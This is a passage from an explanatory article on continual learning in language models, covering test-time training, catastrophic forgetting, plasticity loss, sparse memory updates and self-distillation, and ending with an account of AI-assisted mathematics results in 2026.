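W_new = W_old − η × gradient of ‖f(key; W_old) − value‖²

f is the small network and W is its weights, which researchers call *fast weights*. To look something up, the layer gives f a query. If the text defines a "blick" as a small red wrench, f learns to output something like that definition when it receives the key for "blick". Since f can't grow, later text may interfere with what it has stored.

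The model's other weights, called *slow weights*, stay fixed during use and determine the keys, values and queries. Pretraining prepares the model to learn from a text by adjusting the slow weights so that training f makes the next token easier to predict.

In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, predictions kept improving as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, as they do with attention. Mamba, a rival design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000 tokens. But the more powerful version of f was slow to run. *Select-TTT* (2026) identifies one general reason: each update depends on the previous one, while AI chips get their speed from doing many calculations at once. Developers reduce the problem by updating on small batches of tokens.

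*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google, describes a similar memory that changes most when the text is surprising, as measured by the size of the gradient. A sudden mention of a fire in a report would cause a large update, but the important details that follow might not. The model therefore carries part of each update over to the next tokens, and lets old content fade to make room. The paper reports that the model handles more than 2 million tokens and finds hidden facts in long texts more accurately than the models it was compared with.

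In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans from its description because no official code was available. The memory consistently helped, but the full model didn't always beat ordinary designs. They then froze everything except the memory and trained the memory on new articles. Fifty passes made almost no difference, and further training slowly made the model worse. This is weak evidence about large models, because the models tested were small and even the best one guessed hidden words correctly less than 6% of the time. But it suggests that a memory can't learn much if the layers that read from and write to it stay frozen.

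*ATLAS* (2025) calls this kind of method "test time memorization" rather than training, because typically no skill carries over once the software clears the memory.

### Compressing a long document into weights

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's layers as memory. The model, TTT-E2E, has attention that covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on predicting the text it has just read, as in pretraining, so a 128,000-token document produces 128 updates. The updates change only some layers in the last quarter of the network. Each of those layers is paired with a layer that stays fixed, which helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

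Researchers had tried training on the text at hand before. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) cites an experiment in which this reduced a model's uncertainty about the next word from the equivalent of 18.3 equally likely choices to 16.4. But ordinary pretraining optimizes weights to predict well without further updates, so they may not be a good starting point for those updates. Tandon and colleagues simulated the updates during pretraining, measured the loss after them and adjusted the starting weights to reduce it. In a toy model without attention, updating ordinary starting weights barely helped, while updating weights prepared this way worked almost as well as full attention.

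With 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention and read it 2.7 times as fast. But it found a password hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. The updates keep what helps to predict the rest of the text and lose isolated details. An assistant built this way might pick up a law firm's writing style from a huge case file but fail to find the date of one letter.

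Some of TTT-E2E's advantage in prediction can't come from learning during the document, because it appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that ordinary weights have to suit everything that might come later in a text, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the next stretch.

The preparation takes a lot of computation. Training on sequences of 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers usually do most of their pretraining, took 3.4 times as long as with full attention. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids starting from scratch by using weight tables in existing language models. Even so, according to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, both methods needed tens of billions of training tokens to get their gains.

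It is also unclear what task the fast weights should be trained on. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) treats this as the main open design question. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) proposes asking the model questions about earlier text during training, so that its slow weights learn to store what will be useful later.

### A model that writes its own training data

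Repeating a text word for word is a poor way to learn facts from it. In 2025, a team at MIT led by Adam Zweiger and Jyothish Pari described SEAL, a method in which a model writes out the implications of a passage and then trains on what it wrote. During development, the model writes several versions for each passage. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each version, tests the copies on questions about the passage, and trains the model to write more like the versions that led to the best scores.

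The model had to answer the questions without the passage in front of it. Training on the passage alone raised its score only slightly, from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding implications that the model wrote before any reinforcement learning raised the score to 39.7%. SEAL reached 47.0%, about the same as training on material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. SEAL therefore helps the model learn more from the same passage, but testing each version of the written material took 30 to 45 seconds, and the developers needed questions with known answers to teach the model what to write.

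### Training on one hard problem

Reinforcement learning can also focus on a single problem. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, did this with its hardest problems. Tandon and colleagues write that a language model generated easier problems for each hard one, and AlphaProof practiced on those, which gave it some successes to learn from.

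In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the problem it had to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, requires a graded score, such as how fast a program runs, so that the model can improve on even a bad solution. In each round, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and the software updates an adapter. Fifty rounds, or 25,600 attempts, cost about $500.

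Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore calculates each attempt's advantage from an exponential function of its reward R, apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

advantage = e^(βR) ÷ (average of e^(βR)) − 1

A larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. Suppose four attempts score 0, 2, 2 and 3, and β is 2. GRPO would give them advantages of −1.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1, so it would slightly encourage the two attempts that scored 2. TTT-Discover gives −1.0, −0.6, −0.6 and 2.1, so it encourages only the best one. TTT-Discover also starts many attempts from earlier solutions, favoring those that scored well or that it has rarely tried to improve.

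The team tested these parts separately on a contest to write a fast program for an Nvidia chip. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Weight updates | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Favor the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Raise the average score | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favor the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |

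Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference, and weight updates did almost nothing without it. But the only one of these versions to beat the human both built on earlier solutions and updated the weights to favor the best attempts.

Weight updates weren't always necessary to set a record. On a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955, TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The same model with fixed weights also beat the old record, reaching 0.380906 in 25,600 independent attempts. On another problem, TTT-Discover failed to match AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches without updating weights.

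TTT-Discover needs very little outside data, since it can work from a problem description, a starting solution and a scoring program. But the model writes about 16,000 tokens per attempt, which adds up to 410 million tokens for one problem, twice as many as a person takes in by adulthood. A mathematician working on the Erdős problem would try far fewer ideas.

The value of the result also depends on how well the score measures what researchers care about. In one experiment, TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity, raising its benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71. Eric Sun, an MIT professor who reviewed the result for the team, warned that better scores in this field may not lead to new biological insights.

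Newer versions try to use less compute or explore more widely. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests strategies, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the solutions. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) trains five adapters at once so that the attempts don't all become alike. Each run takes about 32 hours on one chip with an 8-billion-parameter model.

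### Separate weights for every user

Test-time training makes it harder to serve many people at once. Normally, a chip reads the model's weights from memory once and uses them for many conversations. If every conversation has its own weights, the chip has to store and read each set separately.

In the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, 88 million weights, or about 12% of the model, change during use. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the same share would be 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. A thousand simultaneous conversations, each with its own copy, would need 16 terabytes. The key-value cache of Llama 3 70B reaches 16 gigabytes after about 50,000 tokens, so separate weights could still save memory in very long sessions. Small adapters need much less space but can store less of what the model learns.

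Mistakes can accumulate over a long session. Keeping updates from one photo to the next worked for Sun and colleagues because each photo resembled the one before. An AI office assistant might spend the morning on contracts and the afternoon on a birthday invitation, and what it learned from the contracts could make the invitation worse. It would also often lack a usable training signal, because no program can reliably score, for example, a letter to an upset client.

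Research on updating weights during use is growing quickly, and the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on it. But no leading commercial model is publicly known to take gradient steps for individual users. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel writes that we haven't yet seen models learn different things for different users. Labs publish little about their designs, so some may do this without disclosing it.

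However, a close relative of test-time training (TTT) is already in use. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* notes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models contain layers called Gated DeltaNet, whose fixed-size memory changes as the model reads. Gated DeltaNet extends a design called DeltaNet, which is mathematically the same as a TTT layer whose small network is a single table of numbers trained to match keys with values. Whether a released model uses test-time training therefore depends partly on whether this kind of memory counts, though the memory doesn't give the model any lasting skill.

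Discarding the updates prevents a bad one from permanently damaging the model, but the good ones are lost too. After a TTT-Discover run, a developer keeps the fast program, but a similar project next month would start from the original weights and cost about another $500. Saving the adapter might not help much, since TTT-Discover trains it to produce one excellent solution, even if the model gets worse at everything else.

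## Keeping what is learned after deployment

Saving the updates would let a model use what it learned from one task in the next. But developers usually freeze a model's weights before release and put any improvements into its successor. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that simply continuing to train a network on new data rarely works well, because the new data has either too much effect or too little. When there is a large amount of new data, developers have most often discarded the old network and trained another from scratch on the old and new data combined.

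Frozen weights are also easier to test. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI publication Transformer, quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi warning that if a model keeps learning after release, its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. The article adds that malicious users could easily teach a chatbot to be racist if every piece of feedback changed its weights. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing these certifications, rather than the computing time.

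### Catastrophic forgetting

A network with only two weights is enough to show why new training destroys old skills. Its output is

w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input

In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right output is 2. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the right output is 3.

Both weights start at zero. Training on task A raises them equally until each is 1, which gives the right output, 1 + 1 = 2. Training on task B then changes only w₁, because w₂ is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the output. Once w₁ reaches 3, the network gets task B right, but on task A it now outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

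The network could have learned both tasks, since setting w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 solves both. But task B's examples don't push w₂ down, so training on task B alone never reaches that solution.

Large models have the same problem because most of their weights contribute to many skills. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy worked answers to chemistry questions. Its chemistry score rose from 32% to 66%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 74% to 35%.

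People forget too, but usually more gradually. According to the Transformer article, one reason is that the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network on a long series of image tasks. In each task, it had to tell apart a new pair of objects, such as cats and houses. The network got up to 88% of test images right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little or no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, even though the tasks hadn't become any harder.

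In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its environment stayed the same. After 20 million steps, it was failing every attempt.

Many of the networks' units had become almost inactive and contributed little to further learning. Dohare and colleagues therefore developed *continual backpropagation*, which works like ordinary training but keeps resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values. This maintained plasticity for as long as they ran the image tasks. Penalizing large weights also helped in many cases. In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026), the group tried resetting individual weights instead of whole units.

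Those networks were small and didn't process language. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese.

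At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. The researchers fitted a formula to the point at which this decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that converts tokens into numbers, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size lets it train on only 77% more tokens before the decline starts. A model with 8 billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after about 10 trillion tokens, fewer than the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, the formula gives about 2,000 trillion tokens, far more than any known training run. That extrapolates to a model 16,000 times larger than any in the experiment, but it suggests that forgetting is the more urgent problem for the biggest models. The measured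 effect was also fairly small. The models learned somewhat more slowly but did not collapse as the robot did.

How abruptly the training data changes also affects plasticity. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks keep their plasticity much longer when one task blends slowly into the next. Most earlier experiments had switched tasks abruptly. But gradual change may only postpone plasticity loss, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw it in three small models that learned from a steady mixture of all eight languages.

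### Why a week of work teaches a model so little

When an assistant spends a week helping a museum arrange loans of paintings, the most useful thing it could learn might be that one insurer rejects any form without a recent condition report. Training the model to predict the week's transcript, as in pretraining, could store this rule in the weights, but it would give every token the same importance, so the rule would count for no more than a greeting or a tracking number. It would also make the assistant more likely to repeat its own mistakes from that week.

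In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel objects that people get better at a job by keeping a few insights and forgetting most of the rest, not by memorizing everything that happened there.

This kind of training is bad even at teaching facts. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training. It then got every detail right on only 9% of questions about the disasters. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 7%. Training on questions and answers that another model had written from the articles raised both scores to 80%. These examples contained the same facts but resembled the situations in which the model would need them.

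The museum's week also contains very little data. At 2,000 words an hour, 40 hours of work contain 80,000 words, or about 104,000 tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used half a million tokens for every training step, even for their smallest model, so the whole week would fill about a fifth of one step.

A developer could repeat the week's text many times or take larger training steps, but both can damage the model. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a single user's data is narrow as well as scarce, so repeated updates on it are especially likely to destroy general abilities. When they trained all of a model's weights on individual facts, larger steps left it worse than before at both the new facts and its old skills.

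### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

The simplest remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which mixes examples from earlier training with the new ones. In the two-weight network, alternating between tasks A and B would push w₁ toward 3 and w₂ toward −1, so the network would learn both. Developers can use replay to update a large model without retraining it from scratch.

Replay works well, but the more a model has learned, the more it has to rehearse. Lin and colleagues add that modern models go through several stages of training, so a developer has to preserve what the model learned in each one, including general knowledge and the habit of following instructions. If the museum's assistant learned something every day, replay could easily take far more computation than learning the new lesson.

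*Regularization* penalizes changes to the weights, so it doesn't require storing old examples. *Elastic weight consolidation*, a well-known version from 2017, penalizes changes most heavily for weights that mattered to earlier tasks. In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to task A. If the penalty is as strong as the pressure to learn task B, training ends with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network then outputs 3 instead of 2 on task A, and 2 instead of 3 on task B. It forgets less of task A than it would without the penalty, but it also learns less of task B, because solving both tasks requires changing w₂ and the penalty holds it at its old value.

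Small adapters such as LoRA involve a similar compromise. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that found LoRA forgets less than full training but also learns less. An adapter can still change how the model handles old tasks while it is active.

### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to separate new knowledge from old by giving a model a memory with a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but these are stored as permanent weights instead of being computed from the current text. For each token, the model finds the slots whose keys best match the token's query and combines their values. Because it reads at most 128 slots per token, different facts can use mostly different slots.

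Some slots are useful for almost everything, such as basic grammar, and changing them would damage many skills. The training program therefore gives each slot a score:

share of the current batch's lookups that use the slot × ln(1,001 ÷ (b + 1))

Here b is how many of 1,000 background batches of general text used the slot. A slot that all 1,000 used scores zero, however often the new text uses it. If only one background batch used a slot, the logarithm is 6.2. The program updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves everything else unchanged.

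The researchers used the sparse method to teach a model with about 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. Its score on a different set of general-knowledge questions then fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights of an ordinary model on the same facts, and by 71% when they used LoRA. The model trained with the sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two.

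However, the researchers filled each 64-sequence training batch with paraphrases of one fact, so the model did not learn each fact from a single sentence. Paraphrasing a fact is easy, but doing the same for a skill is harder, because someone has to know what the skill is before they can write 64 good examples of it.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already finished pretraining. It too reports minimal forgetting, whereas training all the weights severely damaged the models' performance on math problems. Both papers mainly tested question answering, so they are good evidence that a model can store new facts without much damage, but much weaker evidence that it can learn a job this way.

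### Layers that learn at different rates

Another approach lets parts of the network change at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), by a Google-led team, describes an ordinary transformer as having only two speeds. Attention takes in something new with every token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training.

Their model, Hope, adds layers in between. One might update every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand. The fast layers adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while the slow ones keep it longer. If a fast layer forgets something a slower one still holds, the model may be able to recover part of it.

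The team tested this by having models learn to translate from two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, using reference materials. When the models learned only one language, Hope did as well as or better than ordinary in-context learning. When they learned one after the other, ordinary in-context learning got much worse, but a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory kept almost all of its ability. Hope also did better than elastic weight consolidation at sorting text into a growing number of categories, such as different kinds of banking request.

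Hope's memory for details was much weaker. In one test, models had to find a particular item among several similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens. A transformer succeeded 61% of the time and Hope 15%. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention also succeeded 61% of the time, so the slower layers seem to work better as an addition to attention than as a replacement for it.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning wasn't a breakthrough and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less." Liu's broader objection is that people still choose and package the training data. A person in a new job has to notice on their own what is worth learning. Behrouz also doubted that the method would be enough on its own.

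### Learning from a better-informed copy

*On-policy self-distillation* makes use of the fact that models already learn well within a session. The aim is for the model to behave as it would with a helpful document or a long session in its context, even when that context is gone:

1. The ordinary model attempts a task. It is the student.
2. The software gives the same task to a copy of the model, the teacher, along with extra information, such as an expert's answer or a record of the session.
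3. The teacher doesn't write its own answer. At each point in the student's answer, it calculates how probable every possible next token would be.
4. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

"On-policy" means that the student trains on its own attempts rather than on someone else's. The usual measure of the difference at each token is

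Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability the student gives a token, q is the probability the teacher gives it, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the student would begin a letter with "Hi" 80% of the time and "Dear" 20%, but the teacher has read that the client is formal and prefers "Dear" 90% to 10%, the difference is 1.36. Training on the letter makes "Dear" more likely. Where the two already agree, the difference is zero and the weights don't need to change. Shenfeld and colleagues found that swapping p and q worked better in practice, but the principle is the same.

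This feedback is much more detailed than a pass or a fail, and it needs no program to score the result. It also changes the model less than fine-tuning on an expert's answers. Those answers may differ from the model's in tone, length and layout as well as in substance, and ordinary fine-tuning copies all of these differences. The teacher here is the same model as the student, so it mostly writes the same way.

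Shenfeld and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model three skills separately. Each cell in the table shows the score on the new skill, followed by the average score on six tests of older abilities.

| Skill | Before training | Copying expert answers | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
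| Medical questions | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned every skill better, and their scores on the older tests fell by at most one point. A single model trained this way on all three skills in turn kept the earlier ones, while a model trained to copy expert answers lost each skill as it started on the next. Self-distillation also worked for the disaster articles. The model got every detail right in 89% of its answers and answered 98% of the indirect questions correctly.

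These results are impressive, but the teacher was given an expert's answer to each training question, and in the disaster test it had both the article and the answer. When it had only the article, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89% to 75%. A week at the museum doesn't provide expert answers, and the record may contain bad advice. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

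The method also depends on the model being good at in-context learning. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the chemistry questions, but with a 14-billion-parameter model it did seven points better. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Student models sometimes picked up odd patterns, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text, because their teachers had been given one.

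### When self-distillation forgets

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Denser ≠ Better* with a related method called SDPO, whose teacher sees feedback or a successful solution rather than an expert demonstration. They trained models on math, science, tool use and programming, in that order, and compared SDPO with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

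SDPO learned faster at first. Training on math raised its score on AIME, a high school math contest, from 33% to 56%, while GRPO reached 45%. But after all four stages, SDPO's math score had fallen to 34%, and its tool-use score was 10%, down from 49% before any training. GRPO finished above its starting point in every category.

One version of SDPO collapsed almost completely after the third stage. In that version, the teacher's weights gradually followed the student's. This lets the teacher benefit from what the student learns, but it can also create a feedback loop in which the teacher picks up an odd pattern in the student's outputs and then reinforces it at every token. Keeping the teacher fixed prevents this loop, but the model trained that way still forgot a great deal. In shorter experiments, updating the teacher only every ten steps was more stable.

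Expert demonstrations may explain part of the difference between the two papers, since they give the teacher something reliable to pass on. The papers also used different task sequences and training settings, so it is hard to be sure. Either way, a method that retains three skills in one experiment may not preserve skills through years of daily updates.

A rare direct comparison of context and weight updates suggests that, for now, most of the benefit comes from context. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing problems in one code repository or repairing queries to one database. Tasks within each setting had a lot in common, so experience with one could help with the next. The researchers scored the model on each task before letting it learn from that task.

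| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No learning between tasks | 28.8% |
| Earlier attempts kept in context | 49.4% |
| Earlier attempts in context, plus GRPO weight updates | 51.6% |

Keeping earlier attempts in context added 20.6 percentage points, and weight updates added only 2.2 more. SDPO helped in some cases and hurt in others. With earlier attempts in context, the model spent less time looking things up, but it often failed to inspect the current problem or check its solution. Weight updates with GRPO restored some of those checks. The model was fairly small and worked through short series of tasks, and weight updates might help more with larger models or longer jobs.

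### Cursor Tab

Some commercial products do update shared weights from use. Cursor Tab, a code editor model, learns from which suggested edits programmers accept. It has two advantages over most office assistants: an accepted edit means roughly the same thing for every user, and the feedback arrives within seconds.

Cursor Tab also has a lot of data. Its 400 million requests a day could provide 50 megabytes of feedback at one bit each. A team of 20 programmers who each make 250 requests a day produces 5,000, so the team would need about 219 years to match one day of Cursor Tab's requests.

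The museum's assistant would have to learn many different things from a few ambiguous events, which is a harder problem than a shortage of clicks. Cursor Tab learns one thing from many similar events. At the museum, nobody presses "accept" when the assistant warns a lender early about a delay, and the result may not be clear for months. A policy that suits this museum may also be wrong for the next one, so averaging their feedback could teach the model something that suits neither.

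Companies can already customize a model's weights to some extent. According to the Transformer article, Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA. But someone has to assemble the training data first, and the model doesn't learn from its later work unless the customer trains it again.

### Whether long contexts are enough

Some people think lasting weight updates may be unnecessary, because models are getting better at learning within a session and sessions are getting longer. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a problem so interesting that researchers can't leave it alone. He expects that scaling up current systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

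Mirtaheri and colleagues' results support this view, as do the high scores that GPT-6 Astra achieved on unfamiliar games without changing its weights. But the cache keeps growing, models have trouble with long contexts, and, as Patel points out, the experience from one session isn't available in the next unless something carries it over.

Current agents can keep some of what they learn in saved notes, but they still have trouble building on earlier work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested this with 120 series of professional assignments, designed by more than 50 experts in fields such as finance, health care and law. Each series has five levels, and an agent has to pass each level to unlock the next. Later levels use information, tools or preferences from earlier ones. The agents could save memories and reusable procedures, but their weights stayed fixed.

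The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the series, even with one chance to revise failed work after feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of levels. Across 17 systems, the median gain from feedback and a second try was only 5.3 percentage points.

These scores depend on accounting skill as well as learning, because an agent that isn't good enough at accounting to pass the first level never gets to show what it would have remembered at the fifth. Stronger models than the ones tested have also come out since. Still, the low scores show that a long context and a memory system weren't enough to make these agents reliable over a series of related assignments.

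### The forecasts

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and a major bottleneck for general AI, and didn't expect anyone to solve it in the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed several months later on Patel's podcast. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic, and said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning would be easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

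With less than a month of 2026 left, whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as "satisfying". Models have become much better at learning within a session, and software can save notes between sessions. If that is enough, his prediction looks fairly good. If "satisfying" means that a model works at a company for months, stores the experience in its weights and keeps its other skills, no published research shows that anyone has managed it. Papers from October and November still treat the problem as open, though labs may have made more progress than they have disclosed.

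Amodei's weaker claim has held up better. Sparse memory updates and self-distillation are both fairly simple, still use neural networks and gradient descent, and greatly reduced forgetting in at least some experiments. But Wang and colleagues' results show that the benefits can disappear quickly over a longer sequence of tasks, and none of these experiments lasted nearly as long as a human career.

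Patel has also become more optimistic. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes how continual learning might work by the end of 2027. A model would work with someone for a week, and if the person gave a thumbs-up, the developer would use self-distillation, dreaming or some newer method to add what the model had learned to the base model. The thumbs-up would be a very crude filter. The museum might approve a week in which the assistant arranged nine loans well but misread the insurance rules on the tenth, and self-distillation could then teach the base model the mistake as well.

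## Fields where data is scarce

The museum's assistant had few loans to learn from and no quick way to find out whether it had handled them well. A field can have the first problem without the second. Nobody has a correct proof of an unproved conjecture to learn from, but once someone writes one, other people or a computer can check it. A drug developer has few examples to learn from and needs years to test a new drug, and a presidential campaign happens only once.

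Scarce data therefore means different things in different fields:

- In mathematics and much of programming, examples of the desired result may be scarce, but checking is cheap.
- In drug development, robotics and laboratory science, examples are scarce and checking is slow or costly.
- In building a company, politics and war, nobody can repeat the events that matter most.

Human experts in these fields also have little data, but they seem to learn more from each example, so a model that needs more data can surpass them only if it gets information from another source.

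### Why checking alone isn't enough

When Patel wrote *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, models had improved much more slowly at using a computer than at coding. Patel notes that the results of computer use are also easy to verify, which is the reason people often give for the rapid progress in math and coding. For example, anyone can tell whether an order went through or a tax return was submitted.

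Patel's explanation is that a field must also be *grindable*, meaning that a model can make many attempts from the same starting point. To teach coding, a developer can take a program with a missing feature, make a thousand identical copies and set an agent to work on each. In a conversation published as *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math* (2026), Patel adds that identical starting points make it possible to tell which actions worked, because if one agent succeeds and another fails, their actions must explain the difference. A shopping website changes from day to day and blocks bots, so a developer can't run many identical attempts on it or compare the results in this way.

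Suppose one way of doing a task works 60% of the time and another works 50%. Reliably finding out which is better takes about 400 attempts with each. If the task is to fix a program, a lab can run all 800 attempts in parallel. An entrepreneur who started a company every two years would need 1,600 years, and the economy would change during that time.

A day trader knows every evening whether the day made money, but can't trade the same day again. A developer can train a model on old prices, but those prices don't react to the model's orders as a real market would.

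The slow progress in computer use isn't conclusive evidence for Patel's theory, since it may have other causes that the essay mentions, such as a lack of good visual data in pretraining. But the theory explains why a shortage of examples has mattered so little in mathematics.

### The mathematics results of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and made progress on 372. It fully solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech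 and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000.

The model made no progress on about 91% of the problems. If a system proposed 4,000 medical treatments and only 372 worked, doctors would have an enormous amount of testing to do. In mathematics, a failed attempt takes some computing time and a little checking. Of the results, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The others still needed human readers, and OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 proofs. Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown math videos, explains in the conversation with Patel that this is a burden because, even if 99 of 100 papers are right, a mathematician can waste a lot of time finding the error in the other one.

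Some of the solved problems were well known. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

The data don't support Patel's suggestion that AI progress leans toward problems solved by finding counterexamples, which can require more persistence than insight. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

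The most famous result came in November. The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the inputs that make it equal zero, determine how irregularly prime numbers are spaced. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's October papers had proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This means the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). Riemann's conjecture would lower that limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, the limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹². There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, so the first limit allows an error of around 5% and the second almost none.

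On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full conjecture that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop," according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Because software could check the proof quickly, mathematicians could accept it even though no person could read it in full.

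MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the proof from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

### How models solve problems without examples

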